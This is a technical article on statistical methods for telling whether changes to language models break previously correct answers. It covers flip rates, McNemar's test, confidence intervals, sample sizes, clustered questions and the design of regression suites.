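For a question that both models get right half the time, the index is no better than a coin toss, because it uses the same average standard error for every question. That average is small because many of the 2,000 questions were always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly. For a question with a 50% success rate, the true standard error is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 10) = 0.22, more than twice the published figure.

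Cacioli acknowledges that a single standard error is a simplification but considers it conservative, because even more changes counted as reliable when easy and hard questions had separate errors. The binomial calculation shows that the single standard error is far from conservative for questions of medium difficulty.

The published counts for the Llama models also contradict each other, because they show more changed questions in a subset than in the full set. The index flagged 426 of all 2,000 questions as changed. It flagged 591 in a subset of 952, which leaves out questions that both models always got right or always got wrong.

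The smaller count may include only questions where the number of correct answers changed by at least three, which would fit the average changes that Cacioli reports. The comparison with single runs appears to use this smaller count. Under a three-answer rule, a question whose success rate stayed at 50% would still look changed 26% of the time.

Cacioli checked the results by shuffling the labels of the old and new models 1,000 times. At least 95% of the shuffles gave no more than 229 improvements, and the same was true of deteriorations. The observed counts, 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, were both higher. But they add up to 591 changed questions, while random swaps would produce a limit of 229 if 426 questions had changed. The counts that match 426 changed questions, about 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, are both below that limit.

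Swapping labels also doesn't affect the number of questions whose results changed, only how many of them count as better or worse. The check can therefore show a tendency toward gains or losses, but not whether more results changed than sampling noise would cause.

Many of the changes are still probably real. If success rates follow a beta distribution with about the consistency that Cacioli measured, two identical models would differ by two or more answers on roughly 250 of the 2,000 questions, and by three or more on roughly 100. Both published counts are well above those figures. The 42% and 25% are harder to trust because they depend on the index's classifications being correct.

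### Better tests for single questions

Fisher's exact test avoids the single standard error. It calculates how often two sets of answers would differ at least as much as observed if both models had the same success rate. With ten answers from each model, a fall from ten right to five is significant at the usual 5% level, but a fall from eight to three isn't. The number of right answers has to differ by at least five if one model scored zero or ten, and by at least six otherwise.

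With ten answers to a question, a team can therefore detect only drastic changes in that question's success rate. With 50 answers from each model, as in Xu and Wu's comparison of GPT versions, it can detect a change of about 20 percentage points even when the success rate is near 50%. A team that tests thousands of questions also has to correct for the number of tests, or chance alone may produce dozens of apparent changes.

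A beta-binomial model makes better use of the data when there are only a few answers per question. It treats the questions' success rates as draws from a beta distribution, whose shape it estimates from the whole test. It then combines this distribution with the answers to each question to estimate the probability that the question's success rate fell. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that a beta-binomial model fitted the results of AI agent tests better than a simple binomial model.

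*Don't Pass@𝑘* (2025) also recommends Bayesian intervals for comparing models from few answers. If all success rates are considered equally likely beforehand, ten correct answers in ten attempts at a question still leave a 95% interval from about 72% to almost 100%. A later failure on that question may reflect a real change, or the model's success rate on it may have been 80% all along.

A beta-binomial model pulls each estimate toward what is typical for the test, so it could understate a change on an unusual question. Splitting the questions by subject reduces this risk if each group is large enough.

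### More questions or more answers to each

With a fixed budget, a team has to choose between asking more questions and asking each one more often. For the change in average accuracy, the standard error is

√((D + P / K) / N)

where N is the number of questions and K is the number of answers each model gives to each question. P is the sampling noise, p × (1 − p) + q × (1 − q) averaged over the questions. D is the variance of the true changes in success rate from one question to another. Extra answers reduce only the noise, while extra questions reduce both terms.

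In the 1,000-question example with 20 flips in each repeat, P is 0.02 and D is about 0.08. If the team can afford 10,000 answers from each model, it could divide them like this:

| Questions | Answers to each | Standard error of the change in accuracy | Detectable change on a single question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.3 points | None |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.9 points | 50 to 60 points |
| 200 | 50 | 2.0 points | About 20 points |

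The team should ask as many different questions as possible, once each, to measure the average effect, but should ask fewer questions, several times each, to learn which answers broke.

Benchmarks often have a fixed number of questions, such as HumanEval's 164 programming tasks, so reducing the error requires collecting more answers to each question. Wang calculates that two models near 50% accuracy on HumanEval must differ by about 11 percentage points to be distinguishable if the comparison ignores that they answered the same questions. Comparing the answers question by question lowers this to about 8 points, and averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

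How much averaging helps depends on how P compares with D. In one example, Wang compares two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. Sampling noise contributed about six times as much to the standard error as the choice of questions did. Averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total standard error to about a quarter.

New questions also take work to write and check. If preparing one takes as much work as collecting c answers from both models, the most efficient number of answers per question is √(c × P / D). With the example's values and c = 100, that is five answers. If new questions take no work, one answer per question is best.

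If a team cares only about the questions in its test, such as requests its product must handle, D drops out of the formula. Sampling noise is then the only source of error, and extra answers are as useful as extra questions.

A model can appear to have changed when only a few answers to each question are averaged. Two sets of five answers from the same model will usually differ a little, and these differences don't cancel out once they are squared. Adding questions doesn't remove this error, because it has the same direction on every question. Wang used five answers per question to estimate how much the true changes varied across questions in MATH500, a mathematics test. Without a correction for sampling noise, the estimate was off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions. The correction estimates the noise from how much the answers to each question vary, then subtracts it.

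A team can also test in two stages, first running every question once or twice, then collecting perhaps 20 new answers from each model for the questions that seemed to break. Only the new answers should count in the second stage, because the team chose these questions for their bad results, some of which were bad luck. A random sample of the questions that didn't flip is worth retesting too, since a question's success rate can fall from 90% to 60% without a break appearing in the first run.

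Nguyen's experiments show why the fresh test matters. Three modified versions of the coding agent beat the original by 1.0 to 6.2 points in their first tests. On new tasks, two scored 0.35 and 0.39 points below the original. The third gained 4.1 points but fell short of the standard of proof Nguyen had set in advance.

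## Tests and intervals when few answers flip

In the 1,000-question example, the intervention fixed 60 answers and broke 40. Chance alone could produce an uneven split, just as 100 coin tosses rarely give exactly 50 heads. A significance test calculates how unusual the observed split would be if breaks and fixes were equally likely. An interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. When few answers flip, some common tests and intervals become unreliable, and even the good ones leave a wide range of possibilities open.

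### McNemar's test

Quinn McNemar published the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results in 1947. It uses only the discordant items, because questions that both models got right or both got wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy. If the intervention left average accuracy unchanged, each discordant item is as likely to be a break as a fix. With n discordant items, the number of breaks then follows a binomial distribution:

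P(k breaks) = C(n, k) / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. For n = 100, the chance of 40 breaks or fewer is 2.8%. Doubling it, to include splits that are equally uneven in the other direction, gives a p-value of 0.057. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

Four versions of the test are in use, and they disagree about the example:

| Version | Calculation | p |
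|---|---|---|
| Exact | Twice the chance of 40 breaks or fewer | 0.057 |
| Mid-p | The exact p minus the chance of exactly 40 breaks | 0.046 |
| Chi-square | (60 − 40)² / 100 = 4.0, looked up in the chi-square distribution | 0.046 |
| Chi-square with continuity correction | (60 − 40 − 1)² / 100 = 3.61, looked up in the same way | 0.057 |

The exact test is conservative because the number of breaks must be a whole number, so only certain p-values are possible. With 100 discordant items, 40 breaks give p = 0.057 and 39 give p = 0.035. A team that uses a 5% threshold therefore raises a false alarm only 3.5% of the time.

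Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated false-alarm rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test averaged 2.0% and the mid-p test 3.5%, and neither exceeded 5% in any scenario. The chi-square test averaged 4.3% but exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, by at most 0.4 points. With the continuity correction, its false-alarm rate was about as low as the exact test's. Tests with lower false-alarm rates miss more real differences, so they need more pairs. To detect a 25-point difference 80% of the time, the exact test needed 49 pairs on average and the mid-p test 43.

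Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using the exact test. Mid-p is a sensible default. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating medical AI, notes that statisticians often prefer mid-p for small and moderate samples. The exact test still has the advantage that its false-alarm rate can't exceed the chosen threshold.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend this version of the test for checking optimized models. They make it one-sided, so it tests only for a decline. In the running example, the one-sided p-value is 0.98 because fixes outnumber breaks. If the counts were reversed, it would be 0.028. When Kübler and colleagues compressed part of Llama 3.1 8B's working memory and attention calculations, accuracy over several benchmarks fell by only 0.79 points, but the one-sided p-value was 0.000017.

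A team has to choose the version of the test before it sees the results, or it could calculate several and report whichever suits it. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a real example where the choice matters. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 10,042 questions, only Gemma 7B was right on 295 questions and only Llama 3 8B was right on 249. The chi-square and mid-p tests both give p = 0.049, while the exact test gives 0.054. The evidence is practically the same just above and just below 0.05, so the size of the difference and its interval are more informative than whether the result is significant.

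### Equal numbers of breaks and fixes

McNemar's test can't show whether an intervention did any damage. If an intervention breaks 200 answers and fixes 200, p = 1, the same as if it had broken one and fixed one. Singh found that compressing a model broke 34 of its 198 answers on one subject and fixed another 34. About a third of the grades changed, but accuracy was identical and p was 1.

Kübler and colleagues define a worse model as one with lower average accuracy, and the test suits that definition. They criticize Dutta and colleagues for treating flips as a sign of degradation, because even an unchanged model produces some. Comparing the flips with this noise floor addresses that objection.

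The test is also misleading when a team reruns only the questions the original model got right. Those questions can't produce fixes, so six breaks caused by noise alone would give p = 0.03.

### What a handful of flips can show

With five breaks and no fixes, the exact two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. With six breaks and no fixes, it is 0.031. The test therefore can't give a p-value of 0.05 or lower with fewer than six discordant items, however many questions the team asked.

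The mid-p and uncorrected chi-square tests are more lenient than the exact test. Five breaks and no fixes give a mid-p of 0.031, and four breaks and no fixes give a p-value of 0.046 on the uncorrected chi-square test. But if breaks and fixes are equally likely, four flips will all go the same way one time in eight. A team that expects very few flips can decide in advance to use the exact test if there are fewer than ten flips.

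*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) met this limit when it compared how well a language model and human listeners detected flaws in recordings, with about eight recordings for each combination of flaw and rating. Only two of the 48 comparisons were significant, and in both, people caught all eight flaws and the model caught none. In some others, the same judge was right on all five recordings where the two disagreed, but five wasn't enough for significance. The study rightly treats the samples as too small to settle the question, not the results as evidence that the judges were equally good.

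The break rate can be above zero even when a test finds no breaks. Suppose a team retests 50 answers that used to be right and all of them are still right. If the true break rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% at r = 5.8%, so 5.8% is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the break rate. When no answers break, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of answers tested. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the team would need 299 answers with no breaks.

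Some formulas hide this uncertainty. In *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations*, Gwozdz and Both (2025) asked two models 28 questions about fire safety. When the prompt contained all the necessary information, both models answered every question correctly. The paper reports a 95% interval of 0.0 to 0.0 for the difference in accuracy. Gwozdz and Both say they used Newcombe's method, which would give an interval of about −12 to +12 points. Their figures instead match the simple normal formula, which gives an interval of zero width when no items are discordant.

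A team can act on a serious break without waiting for a p-value. If a model starts to recommend a dangerous dose of a drug, the team can confirm the problem by repeating the question.

### Intervals for the main measures

For the change in accuracy, the usual paired formula is

standard error = √(b + f − (f − b)² / N) / N

where b is the number of breaks, f the number of fixes and N the number of questions. In the example this is √(100 − 0.4) / 1,000, or 1.0 percentage point. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 0.0 to 4.0 points around the gain of 2.0.

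Someone who had only the two accuracies, 70% and 72%, would have to treat them as coming from separate sets of questions. The standard error would then be

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000) = 2.0 points

and the interval would run from −2.0 to 6.0. Pairing halves the uncertainty because it removes the effect of some questions being harder than others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this standard advice from other sciences to language-model testing, and recommended that reports give the paired differences and their standard errors.

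The paired formula works well for the example but poorly when there are few discordant items. Tango's score interval is better for small tests. It contains every change in accuracy that a test like McNemar's would not reject. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives the formula. In the example, Tango's interval is 0.04 to 4.01 points, almost the same as the paired formula's. For the 28 questions with no discordant items, it is −12 to +12 points.

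The break rate among previously correct answers is a single proportion, 40 out of 700, so the Wilson interval applies:

(b + z²/2 ± z × √(b × (m − b) / m + z²/4)) / (m + z²)

where m is the number of previously correct answers and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 4.2% to 7.7%, around an estimate of 5.7%. The simple normal formula gives almost the same range here, but with one break in 50 it gives −1.9% to 5.9%, which includes impossible values. The Wilson interval is 0.4% to 10.5%.

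The easiest way to get an interval for breaks per fix is to start with the share of flips that are breaks. In the example, 40 of the 100 flips are breaks, which gives an exact 95% interval of 30.3% to 50.3% for the share. A share of s corresponds to a ratio of s / (1 − s), so the interval for breaks per fix is 0.44 to 1.01. This interval just includes 1, which matches the exact p-value of 0.057.

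The same method works when a count is zero. Mitra and Mahmud's privacy test had ten fixes and no breaks, which gives an interval of 0 to 0.45 for the ratio of breaks to fixes. With five breaks and no fixes, the ratio has no finite value, but the interval still has a lower limit of 0.92.

Another common approach adds 0.5 to both counts. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) does this to compare ways of prompting models to write code. Five breaks and no fixes then become 5.5 / 0.5 = 11 breaks per fix. Adding 1 instead would give 6, so the ratio means little without an interval.

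All these intervals assume that the grades are right. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that grades from a language model can produce differences that look highly significant but are false, even if the model usually agrees with people. Arawjo's remedy is to have people grade a sample of the answers, use those grades to estimate the model's bias, and correct the results.

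### Bayesian intervals and their critics

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each value is before the test, and updates it with the results. If every share of breaks among the flips is equally plausible beforehand, the probability that fixes are truly more common than breaks is 97.7% in the example. The remaining 2.3% is exactly half of the mid-p value, so the two methods agree here.

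Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue for Bayesian methods on small tests. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal formulas when there are many questions. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and counted how often each interval contained the true value. Even with 100 questions, the normal formula's 95% interval for a single model's accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to 95%. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, did about as badly as the normal formula.

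The Bayesian approach has a larger advantage for paired models. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, none of the other methods, paired or unpaired, was reliable on small tests. They did not include Tango's interval, so this isn't evidence that a paired comparison has to be Bayesian.

They answer two common objections. One is that normal formulas are usually adequate. They agree for large tests, but reply that nobody can say in advance how large is large enough, and that the better methods take almost no extra effort. The other is that the prior influences the answer. They simulated models much better or worse than a uniform prior suggests, and found that the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal ones. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) states their conclusion more cautiously, saying it holds when researchers can specify an appropriate prior.

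Arawjo reports that, in simulations, the paired Bayesian method from Bowyer and colleagues deteriorated beyond about 125 questions. The method draws 10,000 possible combinations of accuracies and correlation from the prior and gives more weight to those that fit the results. With many questions, hardly any draws fit well, so a few dominate the estimate, which is a likely reason for the deterioration. More draws or a different algorithm would help, but the ordinary paired interval is simpler and adequate for a test of several hundred questions. Arawjo's software does not calculate statistics for fewer than 15 questions.

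The prior matters most when few answers flip. Under a uniform prior over the four cells of the before-and-after table, the expected flip rate is 50%, which is oddly high for mild compression. With 28 questions and no flips, the estimated flip rate would still be 2 / 32, or about 6%. Teams that use such a prior should check how much the result changes under another one.

### Setting a limit on damage in advance

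A short test may miss serious damage, so a non-significant result doesn't show that an intervention is safe. In a non-inferiority test, the team assumes the damage is unacceptable until the data show otherwise. It sets a limit on the damage beforehand, and the intervention passes only if the whole plausible range of damage is below that limit.

Suppose the team allows an intervention to break at most 8% of previously correct answers. In the example, the rate is 5.7% and the one-sided 95% upper bound is 7.3%, so the intervention passes. With a limit of 7%, it would fail even though the observed rate is lower. The limit has to allow for the noise floor, or a noisy model might fail even if nothing had changed.

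Most published non-inferiority tests set the limit on lost accuracy instead. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) allowed a compressed model to score up to 3 points lower, or about 16 of 542 programming tasks. The study justified this margin by comparing it with the smallest gain from moving to a larger model, 5.2 points. After a correction for testing four model sizes, the 3-billion-parameter model passed easily, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models narrowly failed (p = 0.051). The test couldn't rule out that these two lost more than 3 points, but it didn't show that they did.

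As with Raj's limits for steering, a limit on lost accuracy doesn't cap the number of breaks, so a team that cares about breaks needs a separate limit on them. Medical researchers often set separate limits for different kinds of error. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* applied a 5-point margin separately to the share of cancers found and the share of healthy cases correctly cleared.

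An equivalence test sets a limit on change in both directions, which suits compression. Singh applied a 2-point margin to published results for compressed models. Among 309 comparisons involving recent models, 17% were equivalent within that margin and 6% showed a significant difference. For most of the others, the test was too small to establish either. Singh also audited 16 published claims of equivalence and found none with a margin stated in advance.

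Equivalence and a significant difference can also occur together. In *NOLLI* (2026), which gives models the same puzzles in English and Korean, four models did significantly better in one language. But the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the study's preset 10-point equivalence margin.

Singh also calculates how many questions an equivalence test needs if the true difference is zero:

N = (1.645 + 0.842)² × flip rate / margin²

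For the example's flip rate of 10% and a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 1,546 questions. Singh says that this gives an 80% chance of passing, but the chance is actually 60%. The model has to pass two tests, one against a loss and one against a gain. It fails each test 20% of the time and never fails both at once, so it fails 40% of attempts. Getting an 80% chance requires replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula, which raises the number to about 2,140 questions. Singh's published figure for MMLU would rise from 2,164 questions to about 3,000. The original formula is correct for a non-inferiority test, which has only one limit.

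### How many questions a comparison needs

Kotawala gives the corresponding formula for detecting a difference:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (change in accuracy)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% threshold and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detection (80% power). The variance σ² is the flip rate minus the square of the change in accuracy, so it nearly equals the flip rate. In the example it is 0.0996, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 1,950 questions. With 1,000 questions, the smallest gain the team can detect with 80% power is about 2.8 points.

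Two versions of McNemar's test gave p = 0.046 in the example, even though it had only about half the questions it needed. If the true gain is 2 points, the test has roughly an even chance of reaching significance with 1,000 questions, so a repeat with new questions could easily miss the threshold.

Kotawala calls a difference unresolved if the test has fewer questions than the formula requires for a gap of that size. Among 40 comparisons of five small models on four benchmarks, 11 were unresolved: all seven gaps of 2 points or less, four of the ten between 2 and 5 points, and none of the larger ones. Even on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighboring models in the top ten were unresolved.

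As Kotawala acknowledges, putting the observed gap into the formula gives no information beyond the p-value, because one can be calculated from the other. The formula is more useful before the test, when the team can put in the smallest change that would matter to them. They also need an estimate of the flip rate, which a short pilot run can provide.

Kotawala also warns against calculating the sample size for two independent groups and then multiplying it by (1 − correlation) to allow for pairing, because the result can be half the number of questions needed. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, the correct number is 1,028 questions. Kotawala reports that Cohen's textbook formula, G*Power and the pwr package for R all give 736 per group, which becomes 515 after multiplying by 0.7. But statsmodels gives 1,471 per group, which becomes 1,030.

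The error probably comes from the 736, not the adjustment. Comparing two independent groups at these accuracies takes about 1,470 questions in each group, while 736 is the number for comparing one group with a fixed score. The two-sample function in pwr doubles the one-sample figure, so it should give 1,471 too. A team can check its own calculator on this case. If the result after adjustment is near 515, the planned test will be half as large as it should be.

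Questions that never flip take compute to run but don't make a difference in accuracy easier to detect. Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions that are unlikely to flip, and they cut MMLU-Pro almost in half while keeping most of the flips. However, the shortened test overstates the break rate and will miss the rare confident answer that breaks. It is suitable for detecting a decline but not for measuring how much of the full test broke.

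### Questions that come in groups

The methods so far assume that each question provides separate evidence. But benchmarks often include several questions about one passage or several versions of one problem. If an intervention impairs the model's understanding of a passage, five answers about it may break for the same reason.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much a model's score varies when mathematics problems are made from shared templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from one selection to another. When they came from ten templates with ten versions each, it varied by 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% intervals were the same width in both cases, and with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

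For groups of equal size, a standard correction multiplies the variance by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (questions per group − 1) × correlation within groups

For flips, the relevant correlation is between changes, not scores. Two models may both fail every question about a difficult passage, which produces no flips. Suppose the 1,000 questions in the example come from 200 passages with five questions each, and the changes within a passage have a correlation of 0.25. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, so the standard error rises from 1.0 to 1.4 points. The interval for the gain becomes −0.8 to 4.8 points, and the gain is no longer significant.

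McNemar's test in its usual form ignores groups of questions about the same image or passage. *Can LLMs Recover Visual Evidence Lost to Token Compression?* (2026) recommends resampling whole images when a test asks several questions about each one, and the same method works for passages. Miller gives a formula for clustered standard errors that also accounts for these groups. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the one from the ordinary formula.

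Neither method works well with only a few groups, which give too little information about how much groups differ. When Qiu resampled ten whole templates, the intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. With programming tasks from two code repositories, the figure was 53%. Widening the intervals based on a correlation estimated from other problems or from earlier models' results raised coverage to between 93% and 98%.

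Not every label on a question defines a group in this sense. Kotawala treated the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro as groups, which raised the number of unresolved gaps from four to six out of nine. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, the required number of questions rose from 433 to 13,621. But MMLU-Pro always contains the same 14 subjects. When Qiu tested a similar case with a mathematics benchmark, intervals were too narrow when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from one selection to the next, but not when it stayed fixed. The count of 13,621 therefore applies to claims about new subjects, and 433 is appropriate for claims about the subjects in the test.

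### Testing many categories

Teams often want to know which subjects or behaviors got worse. If they test 20 independent categories at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 categories must have a p-value below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. Holm's method is slightly less strict but limits the chance of any false alarm equally well. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 20, the next with 0.05 / 19 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits only the expected share of false alarms among the flagged categories.

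With few flips, these corrections can make it impossible to detect anything. At a threshold of 0.0025, the exact test needs at least ten discordant items in a category, even if all of them go in the same direction. The example has 100 discordant items across 20 categories, an average of five each. A category with 11 breaks and one fix would not pass either, because its p-value is 0.006.

A team can reduce the problem by running fewer tests. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, combined benchmarks of the same type before applying exact McNemar tests with Holm's correction. *FutureBench* (2026) named one comparison as its primary test, labeled the rest exploratory and left them uncorrected. Naming a primary test works if the researchers choose it before seeing the results and don't later present an exploratory finding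 as confirmed.

Exploratory results are still useful for deciding what to test next. The team could write 200 new questions for the category with 11 breaks and one fix, then test both models on only those questions. If it retests only that category, it doesn't need to correct the new result for the other 19.

A team that checks the results repeatedly as answers come in, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, will find differences that don't exist far more than 5% of the time. Kotawala describes a sequential test that remains valid whenever the team stops, but it needs roughly twice as many questions. For the fifth and sixth models on MMLU-Pro, the ordinary exact test gave p = 0.00006, yet the sequential test could not confirm the difference even with all 12,032 questions. A team that can decide on the number of questions in advance is better off doing so and testing once.

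## Regression suites and the search for unlisted side effects

A behavioral regression suite is a fixed set of test cases that a team reruns after every intervention to check whether behavior that used to be right still is. A suite covers only the problems someone anticipated, so researchers have also built automated audits that compare two models' answers and describe differences nobody had listed.

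### Building a suite

Each case consists of an input and a pass rule, which sets out what an acceptable answer must or must not do. A team that runs a customer-service assistant for a shop might start with these:

| Kind of case | Input | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| Core use | "Where is order 1182?" | The assistant looks up order 1182 and reports its status |
| Past failure | A request to refund $40 for order 5120, which once led to a refund of $5,120 | The refund is $40 |
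| Safety | A request for another customer's address | The answer contains no address |

The team draws test cases for core uses from the most common requests and adds a new case for every failure it repairs. A program can check all three rules, which makes them more dependable than asking a person or another model to judge the answer. The team then freezes the inputs, rules and settings, and reruns the whole suite after each change.

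Safety cases need the most deliberate planning because ordinary use rarely produces them. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) starts from six risks, each of which needs its own kind of case: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy leaks, bias, instability after updates, and misuse. For example, a team could test for out-of-scope advice by asking an assistant that explains clinical research software to recommend a treatment, which it should decline to do. Such cases are scarce. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites a survey of open-source projects in which only 7% to 8% of tests covered security, performance and similar requirements.

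An older method helps turn one idea into many cases. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) for programs such as sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive or negative. It has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test checks one simple ability. A classifier should label "I didn't enjoy the meal" as negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't matter. Replacing one city's name with another in a complaint about a flight should leave the label the same.
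- A directional expectation test makes a change that should only push the result one way. Adding "I am furious" to the complaint shouldn't make its label more positive.

The last two types of test need no answer key because they compare a model's answers on two versions of an input. But a model can pass an invariance test by giving the same wrong answer twice.

An agent's past failures are hard to reproduce because it works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a payment system, and a second run rarely takes the same path. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records what the model and the tools return at each step. Its tests replay the recorded results up to the faulty step and run the repaired code from there. In one of the paper's six incidents, a trading agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when the request was for about $1,000. In all six, the test failed with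 the faulty code and passed with the repaired code. A fixed stand-in replaced the model, so these results apply only to the code around a model. Testing an intervention on the model itself requires live answers from that model.

Chawla and Koul also made 192 small alterations to the repairs. Their tests detected 51. Of the rest, 110 made no difference for the one recorded input, and 31 changed only details that the tests ignored. None of the undetected alterations let the recorded unsafe action through, but some might with a different input. A team that adds a past failure to its suite should therefore add variations on it too.

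### Why a suite of past successes makes an unchanged model look worse

Many teams fill a suite with cases that the current model passes, so any later failure looks like a regression. If the model's answers vary from run to run, some of those failures will be false regressions.

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing each of 1,000 cases. A team runs it once, keeps the roughly 800 cases that pass and discards the rest. When the team reruns the same model, each of the 800 cases still has an 80% chance of passing, so about 160 fail. No fixes can appear because the team kept no failed cases. The model's score seems to have dropped from 100% to about 80%, although the model hasn't changed.

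A suite of only failures has the opposite bias. If the team had kept the other 200 cases, about 160 of them would pass on a rerun, so a new prompt that had no effect would seem to fix 80% of them.

Real damage is also hard to see in such a suite. If an intervention lowers the chance of passing from 80% to 75%, about 200 of the 800 cases will fail, and only about 40 of those failures will be due to the intervention.

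The size of the bias depends on how many cases are unstable. Suppose the model always passes 750 cases, always fails 150 and passes the other 100 half the time. Its average is still 80%, but only about 25 of the 800 retained cases will fail on a rerun. Keeping only cases that pass three times in a row reduces this to about six. This stricter rule also removes most of the unstable cases, which are often the first that a small intervention would change.

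There are two better remedies. The team can select cases using one run and take the baseline from another, or it can keep the failed cases too. With an 80% chance of passing every case, an unchanged model would give these results:

| Procedure | Cases | Breaks | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the passed cases and compare with the same run | 800 | 160 | 0 |
| Keep the passed cases but take the baseline from a second run | 800 | 128 | 128 |
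| Keep every case | 1,000 | 160 | 160 |

In the second row, about 640 cases pass the baseline run and 160 fail it. The next run breaks a fifth of the 640 and fixes four-fifths of the 160. Both remedies balance the breaks and fixes but don't remove the noise, so the team still has to measure the noise floor.

### Why one failed case says little

When an ordinary program fails a test it used to pass, the programmer looks for a fault. But Huo and colleagues note that a language model can pass a test in one run and fail it in the next even if nothing has changed.

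Groups of related cases, called slices, give stronger evidence than single cases. Suppose 20 cases concern refunds and the old model passes each one 90% of the time. An unchanged model will fail at least one of them in 88% of runs. It will fail six or more in only about 1%, so six failures would be good reason to suspect that the new model is worse at refunds. The average over the whole suite could easily hide such a problem.

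A team can define slices by topic or use before running anything. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) instead form them automatically. They tested an agent that repairs software on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. From the log of each run, they took ten measurements, such as the share of steps the agent spent on testing and whether it edited the same files as the accepted repair. A search program then grouped tasks with similar measurements and the same outcome into slices of 5 to 19 tasks.

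They examined four changes and counted a slice as regressed if its failure rate rose at all:

| Change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Regressed slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| First prompt revision | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second prompt revision | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

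Three of the changes improved the overall result, yet each of them had slices with more failures.

Some of these regressions are probably noise. The slices come from the same run that serves as the baseline, so the selection effect applies to them. If a slice contains five tasks that the agent solved in that run, and the agent's true success rate on each is 95%, an unchanged agent will fail at least one 23% of the time, and the slice will count as regressed. At a success rate of 80%, this happens 67% of the time. Muse and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which reduces this noise but doesn't eliminate it. A second run of the original agent would show how many slices regress by chance.

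The same problem affects their evidence that the slices are consistent. On average, 97% to 98% of the tasks in a slice had the same outcome, compared with 74% to 84% for two standard clustering methods. But the search used those outcomes to form the slices, so agreement in a new run would probably be lower.

CASPER's second stage tries to find the regressed slices without rerunning every task. It runs one to four tasks from each slice on the new version and ranks the slices by how likely they are to have regressed. Muse and colleagues scored each ranking by how early the regressed slices appeared in it. CASPER scored 8% to 49% higher than a random order across the 16 combinations of change and sample size. With one task per slice, the advantage was 8% to 34%. Four tasks per slice usually worked better, but that meant running 208 or 240 of the 500 tasks, so it skipped only about half of them.

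### Pass, fail and inconclusive

A team can also run each case many times and estimate how often the model passes it. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes three possible verdicts, based on a 95% Wilson interval for the pass rate:

- pass, if the whole interval is at or above a threshold set in advance
- fail, if the whole interval is below the threshold
- inconclusive, if the interval includes values on both sides of it.

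Suppose the threshold is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its runs. The interval is 79% to 96% after 50 runs and 83% to 94% after 100, so the verdict is inconclusive both times. After 200 runs, the interval is 85.1% to 93.4%, so the agent passes. If the only verdicts were pass and fail, the team would have had to accept or reject the agent after 50 runs on weak evidence.

A similar rule applies when comparing two versions. The new version fails if its pass rate is significantly lower and the drop is at least as large as a minimum the team chose beforehand. It passes if the drop isn't significant and the test had enough runs to detect a drop of that minimum size. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

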